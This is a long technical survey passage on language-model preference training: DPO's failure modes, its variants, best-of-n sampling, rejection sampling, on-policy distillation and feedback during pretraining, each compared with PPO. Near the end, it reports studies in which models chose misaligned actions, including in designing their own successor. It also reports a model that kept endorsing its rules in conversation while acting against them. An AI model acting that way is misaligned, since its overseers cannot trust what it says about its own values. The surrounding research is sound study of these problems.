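DPO's loss depends on the gap between the two log-ratios. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) stresses that the loss does not constrain either probability by itself. In the worked example, log-ratios of +2 and −3 gave a loss of 0.47. Log-ratios of −10 and −15 give the same loss, but they mean the policy is about 22,000 times less likely than the reference model to write the preferred answer. The lost probability must have gone to other answers.

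Several groups noticed that the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answer tend to fall during DPO. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answer's probability. They studied it on a simple task, in which a model read a statement and replied with one word to show whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned the model on the preferred word, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

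| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Probability before | Lowest probability | Words that gained included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.03 | "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No" |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | "Yes" |

The result in the first row is harmless, since "yes" in lower case means the same as "Yes". In the last row, training a model to say "No" instead of "Never" made it say "Yes".

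This happens because models represent each token as a long list of numbers, and tokens with related meanings tend to have similar lists. DPO pushes the model along the difference between the lists for the preferred and rejected tokens. "No" and "Never" share a negative meaning, so subtracting one list from the other largely removes it, and what is left can point towards "Yes". For longer answers, the researchers found that displacement was worst when the model's internal representations of the two answers were similar.

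This can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two answers had the most similar representations prevented the drop, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss to keep the chosen answer's probability from falling.

A fall in the probability of the chosen answers is not always a problem. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on these answers before DPO, so it already gives them a high probability, and almost any change to the model makes them less likely on average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that summaries at first improved as the chosen answers became less likely, and got worse only later. Song and colleagues add that if every answer in the data is mediocre,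 a good policy should shift probability to better answers outside the data. Whether the fall is harmful depends on which answers become more likely instead, and the loss does not measure this.

Researchers were still working on displacement in 2026. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) calls it a critical issue for DPO and related methods. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a term to the loss that keeps the combined probability of the two answers steady, so that less probability can shift to answers outside the pair.

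### Overoptimization without a reward model

DPO overoptimises much as reinforcement learning does. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* measured this on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. The researchers trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using DPO and two related methods at seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

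Quality rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the reference model. With the looser KL settings, the models peaked after about a quarter of the data, then got worse over the rest of the single pass. The smallest model began to get worse almost immediately, while the largest held up better. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fit about as well as their formula, so the exact shape of the curve remains uncertain.

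Part of the problem was length, which smaller models relied on more heavily as a sign of quality. But a version of DPO that corrected for length also overoptimised. Neither DPO's loss nor the accuracy of its implicit reward on comparisons was closely related to the quality of the summaries. Developers therefore have to judge answers generated by the policy at several points in the run, as with PPO. This requires some generation, but far less than PPO needs for training.

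### When the policy cannot represent the reward

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO can fail even with unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly, whereas the failures above could all in principle come from too little data. They challenge the assumption that a policy can give any answer any probability. A real model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so changing the probability of one answer changes others too.

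In their example, three answers have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the answers probabilities in proportion to

$$e^{\theta}, \quad e^{-\theta}, \quad 1$$

It starts with θ at zero and a third of the probability on each answer. Making the first answer more likely always makes the second less likely. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third, and people prefer the first 73% of the time. With a β of 1, DPO matches this preference by setting θ to 1. The first answer's probability rises from 33% to 67%, but the probability of the second, which is the best of the three, falls to 9%. The average reward drops from 2 to 1.85.

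Reinforcement learning with the true rewards would set θ to about −1. The best answer would then have about two-thirds of the probability, and the average reward would be 2.42. DPO would also move θ in the right direction if most of the comparisons were between the first two answers. Its result depends on which pairs the developer collected, because it fits the closest reward that the policy can represent and gives common pairs more weight. The example meets Song and colleagues' coverage condition with a *C* of 3, so good coverage is not enough when the policy is this inflexible.

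No real language model is as inflexible as this one. In the comparison, reinforcement learning also gets the true rewards, which no developer has. Still, Gopalan and colleagues found a practical effect when they added extra variables to DPO's loss to absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot represent, a method they called AuxDPO. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many subjects, Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.4% before preference training. After training on a general preference dataset, it scored 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. They compared AuxDPO only with DPO and two of its variants, so the result does not show how PPO would have done.

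### IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO

DPO has dozens of variants. Four of the best known are identity preference optimisation (IPO), Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) and simple preference optimisation (SimPO).

| Method | What it drops | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | Nothing | Aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one |
| KTO | The pairs | Learns from separate ratings of single answers |
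| ORPO | The reference model and the separate SFT stage | Adds a preference term to the SFT loss |
| SimPO | The reference model | Scores an answer by its average log-probability per token |

IPO changes DPO's loss, which keeps falling however far the policy moves if all the labels for a pair agree, as they must when there is only one. With a β of 0.1, DPO's loss is 0.47 when the log-ratios differ by 5, 0.31 when they differ by 10 and 0.05 when they differ by 30. IPO's loss is the squared distance between the margin (β times the difference) and 1, which gives 0.25, 0 and 4. It rises once the difference passes 10, and this pulls the policy back. In the experiments on Reddit summaries, IPO overoptimised less than DPO, and with the largest model it hardly overoptimised at all.

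KTO makes data cheaper to collect, because a product's users can give single answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down instead of comparing two. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests some caution about learning from such ratings.

Dropping the reference model, as ORPO and SimPO do, saves either a little more memory or the single pass that computes the reference probabilities. *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (2025) describes SimPO as a simplification of DPO's reward. SimPO uses the average log-probability per token, so an answer's score doesn't depend directly on its length, whereas a total log-probability becomes more negative with every token. But without a reference model, the loss no longer includes a measure of how far the policy has moved, so the developer has to limit that movement in other ways, such as a low learning rate or a short run.

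### Why Meta chose DPO for Llama 3

Meta gave DPO its most prominent early endorsement by using it for Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta also explored PPO and similar algorithms, but found that DPO took less compute for large models and performed better, especially on tests of following precise instructions. Meta gives no scores for this comparison, so it is hard to tell how much effort went into tuning PPO.

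Meta combined DPO with a reward model to train Llama 3. It trained the reward model on its human comparisons, generated between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt with the latest policy, and used the reward model to pick the best one for SFT, which was followed by DPO. Meta repeated the whole cycle six times, which required a great deal of generation. The generation took place between training runs, so it did not hold up each update as it does in PPO.

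Several details of Meta's recipe address the weaknesses described above. For DPO, Meta mainly used the newest comparisons, between answers from the best models of the previous rounds, which kept the data close to what the current policy would write. Labellers rated how strongly they preferred an answer on a four-point scale, and Meta kept only pairs in the top two categories, which removed many of the near-identical pairs that Razin and colleagues later linked to displacement. Meta also added an SFT term for the chosen answer, with a weight of 0.2, partly to stop its probability from falling.

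Meta also changed the loss to exclude the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a message. These tokens appear in both the chosen and the rejected answer, so DPO pushes their probability up and down at the same time. Meta suspected that this made some models repeat themselves at the end of an answer or stop abruptly.

### What open developers do now

By 2025, leading open recipes that used DPO usually followed it with reinforcement learning. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Olmo 3* (2025) keeps this order for a model that reasons before it answers. The table shows some of the 32-billion-parameter version's scores after each stage.

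| Test | SFT | DPO | RL, 750 steps | RL, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025: mathematics | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench: programming | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench: precise instructions | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2: chat, with an AI judge | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

DPO produced most of the gain in programming and all of the gain in chat. It made the model slightly worse at following precise instructions, which reinforcement learning later improved greatly. The longer reinforcement learning run also erased DPO's gain in chat, which suggests that the model learned different things from the two stages. The developers found that reinforcement learning improved the model more after DPO than directly after SFT.

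*Thomson* (2026) similarly uses DPO as a cheaper way to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. It has no separate SFT stage. A first round of DPO covers a broad mixture of preferences, and a second trains the model for research tasks with tools, on sequences of up to 64,000 tokens.

Other developers rely on SFT and reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes four stages in DeepSeek-R1's training: SFT, reinforcement learning, SFT on the model's own best answers, and more reinforcement learning. It describes a similar sequence for Qwen3. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia combined SFT and reinforcement learning with distillation from several specialist models. Lambert identifies this kind of specialisation as the main change in open recipes in 2026.

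One of the specialists in Nvidia's next models handles human preferences, the job Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO for. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that Nvidia trained this specialist mainly with RLHF. A generative reward model compares each of the policy's answers with a fixed answer from Gemma 4 31B, another company's open model, and the reward is the average of its scores on a rubric. To save compute, Nvidia trained the reward model to reason more briefly before scoring.

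## Supervised alternatives: demonstrations, selected answers and distillation

DPO avoids reinforcement learning by changing the loss. A developer can also keep the ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss and train on better answers. People can write these answers, or the model can generate several and a reward model can pick one. A stronger model can also act as a teacher, and in the newest version the teacher scores every token generated by the model being trained.

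### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how well a model could perform after fine-tuning on example answers alone. They fine-tuned LLaMa 65B, an open model from Meta, on 1,000 pairs of prompts and answers. They collected 750 pairs from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, wrote 200 themselves and took 50 from a public set of language tasks. They varied the prompts as much as possible but kept the answers in the style of a helpful assistant.

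The examples came to about 750,000 tokens, and training went through them 15 times. This took between 0.05 and 0.14 petaflop/s-days, depending on padding, by the same arithmetic used earlier for InstructGPT. One A100 running at peak speed would need 4 to 11 hours. Writing the examples probably cost more than training on them, since the researchers describe such writing as laborious.

Crowd workers then compared answers from LIMA and other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with PPO. LIMA also did better than a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples written by another model.

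The result against davinci-003 is weaker evidence against the reinforcement learning stage than it looks, because the two models had different base models and different data. A fair test would have added reinforcement learning to LIMA itself. The percentages also count ties in LIMA's favour. The researchers wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, and they admit that the people who wrote them had significant contact with those who wrote the training prompts.

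LIMA was weaker on safety, and only 13 of its training examples showed how to refuse a harmful request. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worst when that intent was implicit. More examples of refusals could have helped, so this is a limit of using only a thousand demonstrations rather than of demonstrations in general.

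### Does fine-tuning teach only style?

Zhou and colleagues' "superficial alignment hypothesis" holds that alignment mostly teaches format. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested this on tasks with right answers in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and other copies on 1,000 examples of a particular task.

| Test | Trained on LIMA's examples | Trained on the task |
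|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| Questions that need several steps (SubQA) | 21% | 36% |

They also had GPT-4o compare the two models' answers to the mathematics questions, using LIMA's judging prompt. It preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers 84.4% of the time and the far more accurate model's 0.24%. An AI judge's preferences can therefore hide a large difference in ability. Zhou and colleagues relied mainly on human judges, who may be harder to fool, but they also reported that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

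About 100 examples were enough to correct most formatting errors, but reasoning errors kept falling as the researchers added more. Scores followed a power law, rising in proportion to *D*^(1/*b*), where *D* is the number of examples. If *b* were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.6.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by isolating the part of alignment that a simple change to the model's output layer can reproduce. That part alone made a base model safe and less toxic, but left it behind the aligned model on mathematics and TruthfulQA. This suggests that the hypothesis fits refusals and tone better than reasoning.

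Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the dispute comes from a vague definition. They measure how much information it takes to adapt a model with parameters θ to a task *T*. The answer is the length of the shortest program *P* that uses the model and scores at least δ:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

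The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of added parameters. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so the researchers looked for short programs that worked. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised OLMo 3 32B's score on GSM8K to 72.2%. Without a program, none of the three base models they tested scored above 29.6%. A program of 151 kilobytes reached 78.4%.

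Both sides can be right under this definition, because a few hundred bytes can bring out most of a model's ability at school mathematics, while the last few points of its score may take far more. A smaller model, SmolLM3, stopped improving on the same test only when the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes.

This does not settle whether reinforcement learning is necessary, because the measure includes only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. InstructGPT's rankings held at most 77 kilobytes of information, so what it learned from them was also "superficial" in this sense. A small change can still be hard to find by imitation if nobody has written examples of it.

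### Picking the best of several answers

Gao and colleagues used best-of-*n* sampling to study overoptimization, but a developer can also use it to answer users without further training the language model. For each request, the model generates *n* answers and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. If people scored the answers themselves, choosing one of 16 would convey at most 4 bits of information about what they want.

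The formula given earlier for its KL divergence limits how far the method can move from the original model, and it has a short derivation. Suppose no two answers have the same score, and let *u* be the share of the model's answers that score lower than a given one. For an ordinary answer, every value of *u* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of *n*, the probability density is *nu*^(*n*−1), which gives a KL divergence of

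$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Ties make the true figure lower, so this is an upper bound. For example, a model that always writes the same answer has a divergence of zero for any *n*. Also, no answer can become more than *n* times as likely as before.

The table gives the chosen answer's average score, in standard deviations above the model's usual average, assuming that scores follow a normal distribution.

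| Answers per request | Largest KL divergence | Average score of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 2.34 |

Each row takes four times as much compute to generate as the one above, for a smaller gain. That compute is also needed again for every request. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days, or about 5.2 × 10²¹ operations. Writing 15 extra answers of 100 tokens with the same 175-billion-parameter model takes about 5.3 × 10¹⁴ operations, so after about 10 million requests best-of-16 would have used more compute than the whole reinforcement learning stage. A popular chatbot would reach that number quickly, but a tool for one company's staff might never reach it.

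The quality of the result depends on the reward model, as it does in reinforcement learning. In the earlier example with three possible answers, choosing the best of 4 samples raises average acceptability from 0.74 to 0.84, but choosing the best of 16 raises it only to 0.76, because a larger sample is more likely to include the third answer, which the reward model overrates.

### Training on the chosen answers

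A developer can do the selection once, during training. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model writes *n* answers to each training prompt, the reward model picks the best, and SFT trains the model to imitate it. The trained model then generates one answer per request, which takes no extra compute. OpenAI's davinci-002 and Meta's Llama 3 learned partly from selected answers of this kind.

For the same number of generated answers, rejection sampling takes far fewer operations than PPO because the model trains on only one answer in *n*. When *n* is 16, it averages about 2.4 operations per parameter per token, compared with 10 for InstructGPT's reinforcement learning loop. The saving in time is smaller, since every answer still has to be generated, which is slow. Rejection sampling is also easier to organise, because no update has to wait for the slowest answer in each small batch.

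The method discards 15 of every 16 answers, so, unlike PPO, it never teaches the model what to avoid. Hard prompts also tend to drop out of the training data. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and the reward is an automatic check, 16 attempts will include a correct answer only about 15% of the time.

In expert iteration, the developer repeats the process with the improved model, and selection becomes much more powerful with each round. If the model learned to reproduce its best-of-16 answers perfectly, the best of 16 new answers would match the best of 256 original ones. A third round would match the best of 4,096, although the model would have written only 48 answers per prompt. The KL divergence could then be as high as 7.3. Models don't imitate perfectly in practice, but the example shows how a few rounds using little compute could take a model well past the point where an imperfect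 reward stops being reliable.

Repeated rounds also come close to reinforcement learning in a more exact sense. Let *w* be 1 for answers that the developer keeps and 0 for the rest. At the start of a round, the SFT update on the kept answers points in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[w(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

which is the direction that REINFORCE would take with *w* as the reward. As training continues, the answers come from an increasingly outdated version of the model. Shorter rounds reduce this difference, and with one update per round it disappears. PPO would still have a KL penalty and a value model, but the developer would already be doing a simple kind of reinforcement learning.

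Training a model on its own earlier answers can harm it even when the answers are not selected. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, describes fine-tuning Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on its own unfiltered answers. The model got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate, although on average the training should have changed nothing. This may happen because each batch differs slightly from the model's average behaviour by chance, so training on it changes the model. The remaining answers then no longer match the model's behaviour, and the errors build up.

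### A teacher that scores every token

Distillation trains one model, the student, to behave like another, the teacher. The simple version is SFT on answers the teacher wrote. It shares a weakness with other SFT in that the student is trained only on situations the teacher gets into, so it has no examples of how to recover from its own mistakes.

In on-policy distillation the student writes the answer and the teacher reads it. Each token's advantage is the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models give it:

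$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.60 and the teacher gives it 0.03, the advantage is log(0.03/0.60), or about −3, and training makes the token less likely. If the student gives it 0.30 and the teacher 0.60, the advantage is 0.69. This calculation is the KL penalty from RLHF, with the teacher in place of the reference model and no other reward. Thinking Machines Lab says that swapping in the teacher can take one line of code in existing reinforcement learning software, so the method is supervised only in a loose sense.

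One test question depends on noticing that ice cubes melt in a hot frying pan. A student model with 4 billion parameters treated it as plain arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher model gave the largest penalties to tokens that began a misleading line of thought, whereas a pass-or-fail reward would not have shown where the mistake was. The teacher did not penalise the wrong final answer, because it was predictable from the preceding tokens.

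The teacher only has to score the tokens in the answer, which is fast. Training can also use unfinished answers, since no token's score depends on how the answer ends. Alibaba's Qwen team compared the method with reinforcement learning on mathematics and science questions, starting from a model that had already been trained on a teacher's answers. Thinking Machines Lab reproduces the figures.

| Training | AIME 2024: mathematics | GPQA Diamond: science | GPU-hours |
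|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| With reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Thinking Machines Lab got a similar result with an 8-billion-parameter student. SFT on answers to 400,000 prompts brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70%, using 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 2 petaflop/s-days. The company estimates that reaching 70% by SFT alone would have taken 2 million prompts. That would have taken 9 times as much compute as distillation if the teacher's answers already existed, and about 30 times as much if the developer had to generate them. Both ratios rest on the assumption that the score would have kept rising at the same rate with more SFT.

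### Someone has to train the teacher

The same article reports that distillation used 50 to 100 times less compute than reinforcement learning. The company first trained a model on mathematics with 70 steps of reinforcement learning. It then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the original, which caught up in fewer than 10 steps, each needing less compute.

That is the compute needed to copy a skill that reinforcement learning has already found. If the first run takes 100 units of compute, training the teacher and one student takes 101 or 102, so distillation has saved nothing. With ten students of the same size, the total is 110 to 120 units, instead of 1,000 to train each one with reinforcement learning. The company similarly thinks that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for good strategies, and that distillation is a shortcut once the search is over.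 The Qwen team's 1,800 GPU-hours also exclude the compute used to train the teacher.

Distillation is therefore most attractive to a company with several models to train, or to a developer who can use someone else's open model as the teacher. The teacher must supply a probability for each of the student's tokens, which rules out many closed models.

On-policy distillation can also repair damage from other training, as pretraining text did for InstructGPT. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of internal company documents and chat data. The model's score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but its instruction-following score fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, then raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the company-knowledge score to 41%.

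Thinking Machines Lab calls this reward "unhackable", because a student can score well only by doing what the teacher would probably do. But if the teacher flatters users, the student will too. The scores may also be less reliable when the student writes text unlike anything the teacher would write. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), which summarizes a later paper on the method's failures, describes the token-by-token version as surprisingly brittle on long tasks.

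### Several specialist teachers

Until 2025, developers of open models usually trained every skill in one very large reinforcement learning run, according to VESSL AI's *How open models actually learn new abilities in 2026* (2026). A growing number now train a separate specialist for each skill, then combine the specialists by on-policy distillation. The student model writes answers in every field, and the relevant specialist scores them. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek V4 were trained this way. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten teachers, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026).

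Specialist models can also be combined in minutes, without training, by averaging their parameters. VESSL AI quotes a comparison in which simple averaging scored 0.328, a more careful merging method scored 0.857, and on-policy distillation scored 0.937.

This use of distillation replaces the single large run, but developers typically still use reinforcement learning to train the specialists, including Nvidia's specialist in human preferences. They can train each specialist separately and retrain one without retraining the others.

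### Feedback during pretraining

All these methods start from a finished base model that has learned to imitate both good and bad text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) asked whether it would be better to use feedback from the start of pretraining. They pretrained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens, with three aims: less offensive text, fewer leaks of personal information and tidier Python code. Automatic tools, rather than people, scored every sentence or line of code.

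The best of their five methods was conditional training. It puts one marker before each passage that scores well and another before each passage that scores badly. The model learns from both kinds of text, and a developer who wants good text starts the prompt with the first marker. This cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011, with little loss of ability. Removing the bad text also worked well, but in two of the three tasks it reduced the model's ability more than any other method did.

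Introducing the markers later was less effective. On personal information, the average score was 0.0013 with markers throughout pretraining, 0.0018 with markers only in the second half and 0.0023 with markers only in the last tenth (lower is better). The researchers also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty after ordinary pretraining, but left it out because they could not make it competitive with supervised fine-tuning. The results therefore compare early and late supervised training, and provide little evidence about RLHF.

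A 6-billion-parameter reward model would need about 42 petaflop/s-days to score GPT-3's 300 billion pretraining tokens, not much less than the 60 that InstructGPT's reinforcement learning took. The larger problem is that a developer who changes the standard has to pretrain the model again, which would take another 3,640 petaflop/s-days for GPT-3.

Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, applied the same idea to much larger models. An AI judge rates each document for qualities such as expertise and accuracy, and the model trains on the document with a label from "low" to "high", or a short written critique, in front of the text. A 7.5-billion-parameter model pretrained this way averaged 48.7 on eight tests of ability, compared with 43.1 for ordinary pretraining. In some experiments the method reached the same score with 2.8 times less compute, even including the compute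 used by the judge.

The advantage of labels shrank after SFT. Across three sets of fine-tuning data, they raised the average score by 1.2, 0.8 and 1.7 points. Labels also did not fully offset the harm from poorly chosen data. A model already trained on 18 trillion tokens scored 92.1% on GSM8K, but further training on a specialised mathematics collection reduced this to 78.3% without labels and 87.5% with them. These experiments measured ability, not alignment, and included no reinforcement learning.

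### Safety lessons in pretraining

Other researchers have added lessons about safety to the pretraining text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and then gave them all the same SFT, including examples of refusing harmful requests. After this, almost no harmful request succeeded with any of the models. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which is unrelated to safety, and tried harmful requests again.

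| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safe text, plus harmful text rewritten to explain the risks | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning markers in harmful text | 8.4% |

Removing all the harmful text made the model less safe, perhaps because it had never learned to recognise a harmful request. The last row also depends on a search that steers the model away from text likely to contain a warning marker, which adds compute to every answer. Adding the markers only during SFT still let about 30% of harmful requests succeed, so the early training made a difference in this case. However, the researchers compared their method with SFT alone, not with a model trained with RLHF or DPO.

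*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studied timing with the same kind of model. With ordinary generation, models were usually safest when the lessons started after 20% or 60% of pretraining, with only safe text before that. With the special search, starting the lessons at the beginning worked best.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how pretraining text about AI affects the way models behave. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens and asked them to choose between two actions in situations such as designing their own successor. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. When synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well made up about 1% of the training text, the rate fell to 9%. On questions for which the researchers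 had written no documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

Much of the effect remained after SFT and DPO. With a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the extra documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. However, its average scores on tests of ability fell by up to 4 points.

Adding the synthetic documents late was almost as effective as including them throughout. In one version, the researchers trained a finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them from the documents. After SFT and DPO, it chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents had been present throughout. A full pretraining run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, so the extra billion tokens should need only about 40, not counting the work of writing the documents. A developer could revise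 the documents without repeating pretraining. But the model only had to choose between two written options, which is an easy test, and the researchers did not try reinforcement learning afterwards.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of late training more severely, with models of up to 110 billion parameters. In their main experiment, a model assigned ships to trade routes. Before SFT, it read 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the most profitable one, so the examples did not show whether fairness or profit motivated the choice.

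When the charter and profit later favoured different ships, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that clearly favoured profit reduced this to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as much as before, so a developer who only asked about its values would have missed the change.

The training also generalized poorly to rules the fine-tuning examples did not cover. Text about the charter raised compliance with two such rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model.

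Baines and colleagues also replaced the final SFT with reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous task. With SFT, reading about the charter had made a 34% difference to how often the model followed it. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the difference was only 8%, and the model usually chose profit. When they let the model reason first, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still picked the profitable ship.

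## Whether the cheaper methods match reinforcement learning

To compare a cheaper method fairly with reinforcement learning, researchers should start both from the same model, train both on the same preference data and put equal effort into tuning them. Some well-known comparisons don't meet these conditions. For example, LIMA and davinci-003 had different base models, and InstructGPT was trained on rankings that weren't used to train the SFT model it was compared with.

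Compute is harder to equalise. PPO usually needs more compute than DPO to train on the same preference comparisons, so a developer with a fixed budget could use DPO and spend the money saved on more comparisons. Most experiments give both methods the same comparisons, so they test how much each method can learn from them but don't show which is the better use of money.

### A tie between PPO and DPO

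In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) made such experiments cheap by simulating the labellers. They created 13 artificial labellers by giving OpenAI's models different instructions, then reversed a quarter of the verdicts at random to imitate human inconsistency. The preference methods all started from LLaMA 7B, fine-tuned on 10,000 example answers, and learned from comparisons on another 10,000 prompts. The researchers then repeated some of the training with human comparisons. The table shows how often judges preferred each model's answers to davinci-003's.

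| Method | Simulated labellers and judges | Human labellers and judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| DPO | 46.8% | Not tested |
| Best of 1,024 answers | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| SFT on 52,000 example answers | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| SFT on 10,000 example answers (the starting model) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Further SFT on the preferred answers | 36.6% | 37.9% |

PPO and DPO tied, although PPO was also trained on 20,000 unlabelled prompts. The simplest supervised methods did much worse. Training a model to imitate the preferred answer in each pair did not improve it, and human judges liked the model trained on 52,000 examples slightly less than the one trained on 10,000.

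PPO gave its best results after 40 to 80 updates, which took less than two hours on eight A100s, or under 16 GPU-hours. One pass of DPO took less than three hours on four A100s, or under 12 GPU-hours. These are upper limits, but they suggest a small difference in compute for a 7-billion-parameter model that writes short answers and needs few updates. Expert iteration took longer than PPO because generating 16 answers to each of 20,000 prompts took about four hours before fine-tuning began.

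### How much tuning matters

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, suspected that PPO's poor results in academic comparisons came from poor tuning. They tested this on programming problems with Code Llama 34B, an open model from Meta. The score is the share of introductory problems that the model solved in at least one of five attempts.

| Training | Problems solved |
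|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% |
| PPO with batches of 64 | 18.0% |
| With normalised advantages | 38.1% |
| With larger batches as well | 42.3% |
| With a reference model that slowly follows the policy as well | 44.4% |

PPO halved the model's programming performance on the first attempt and helped only after tuning. The benefit also depended on model size. With 7 billion parameters, even tuned PPO scored 29.4%, slightly below SFT's 30.0%.

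On a harder set of contest problems, the 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% after SFT and 22.4% after PPO. After DPO it solved 0% and wrote many meaningless fragments of code. Iterative DPO, which trains on new answers from the model being trained, reached 3.2%. The rewards and labels in these experiments came from automatic tests, so a faulty reward model can't explain the difference. But a score of zero means training broke down, and other settings might have prevented that.

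The results were closer on ordinary chat. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO's answers won 42% of comparisons with DPO's and lost 30%, with the rest tied. PPO's lead over iterative DPO was smaller, at 36% to 28%.

In tests on a safety dataset, much of DPO's weakness came from its data. The starting model, Llama 2 7B, had been fine-tuned on examples quite different from the answers in the comparisons. After DPO, it gave safe answers only 55.4% of the time, compared with 99.5% after PPO. Fine-tuning first on safe answers from the dataset raised DPO's rate to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%. Four rounds of iterative DPO reached 99.9%. However, an automatic evaluator rated answers from the two safest DPO versions as much less helpful than PPO's.

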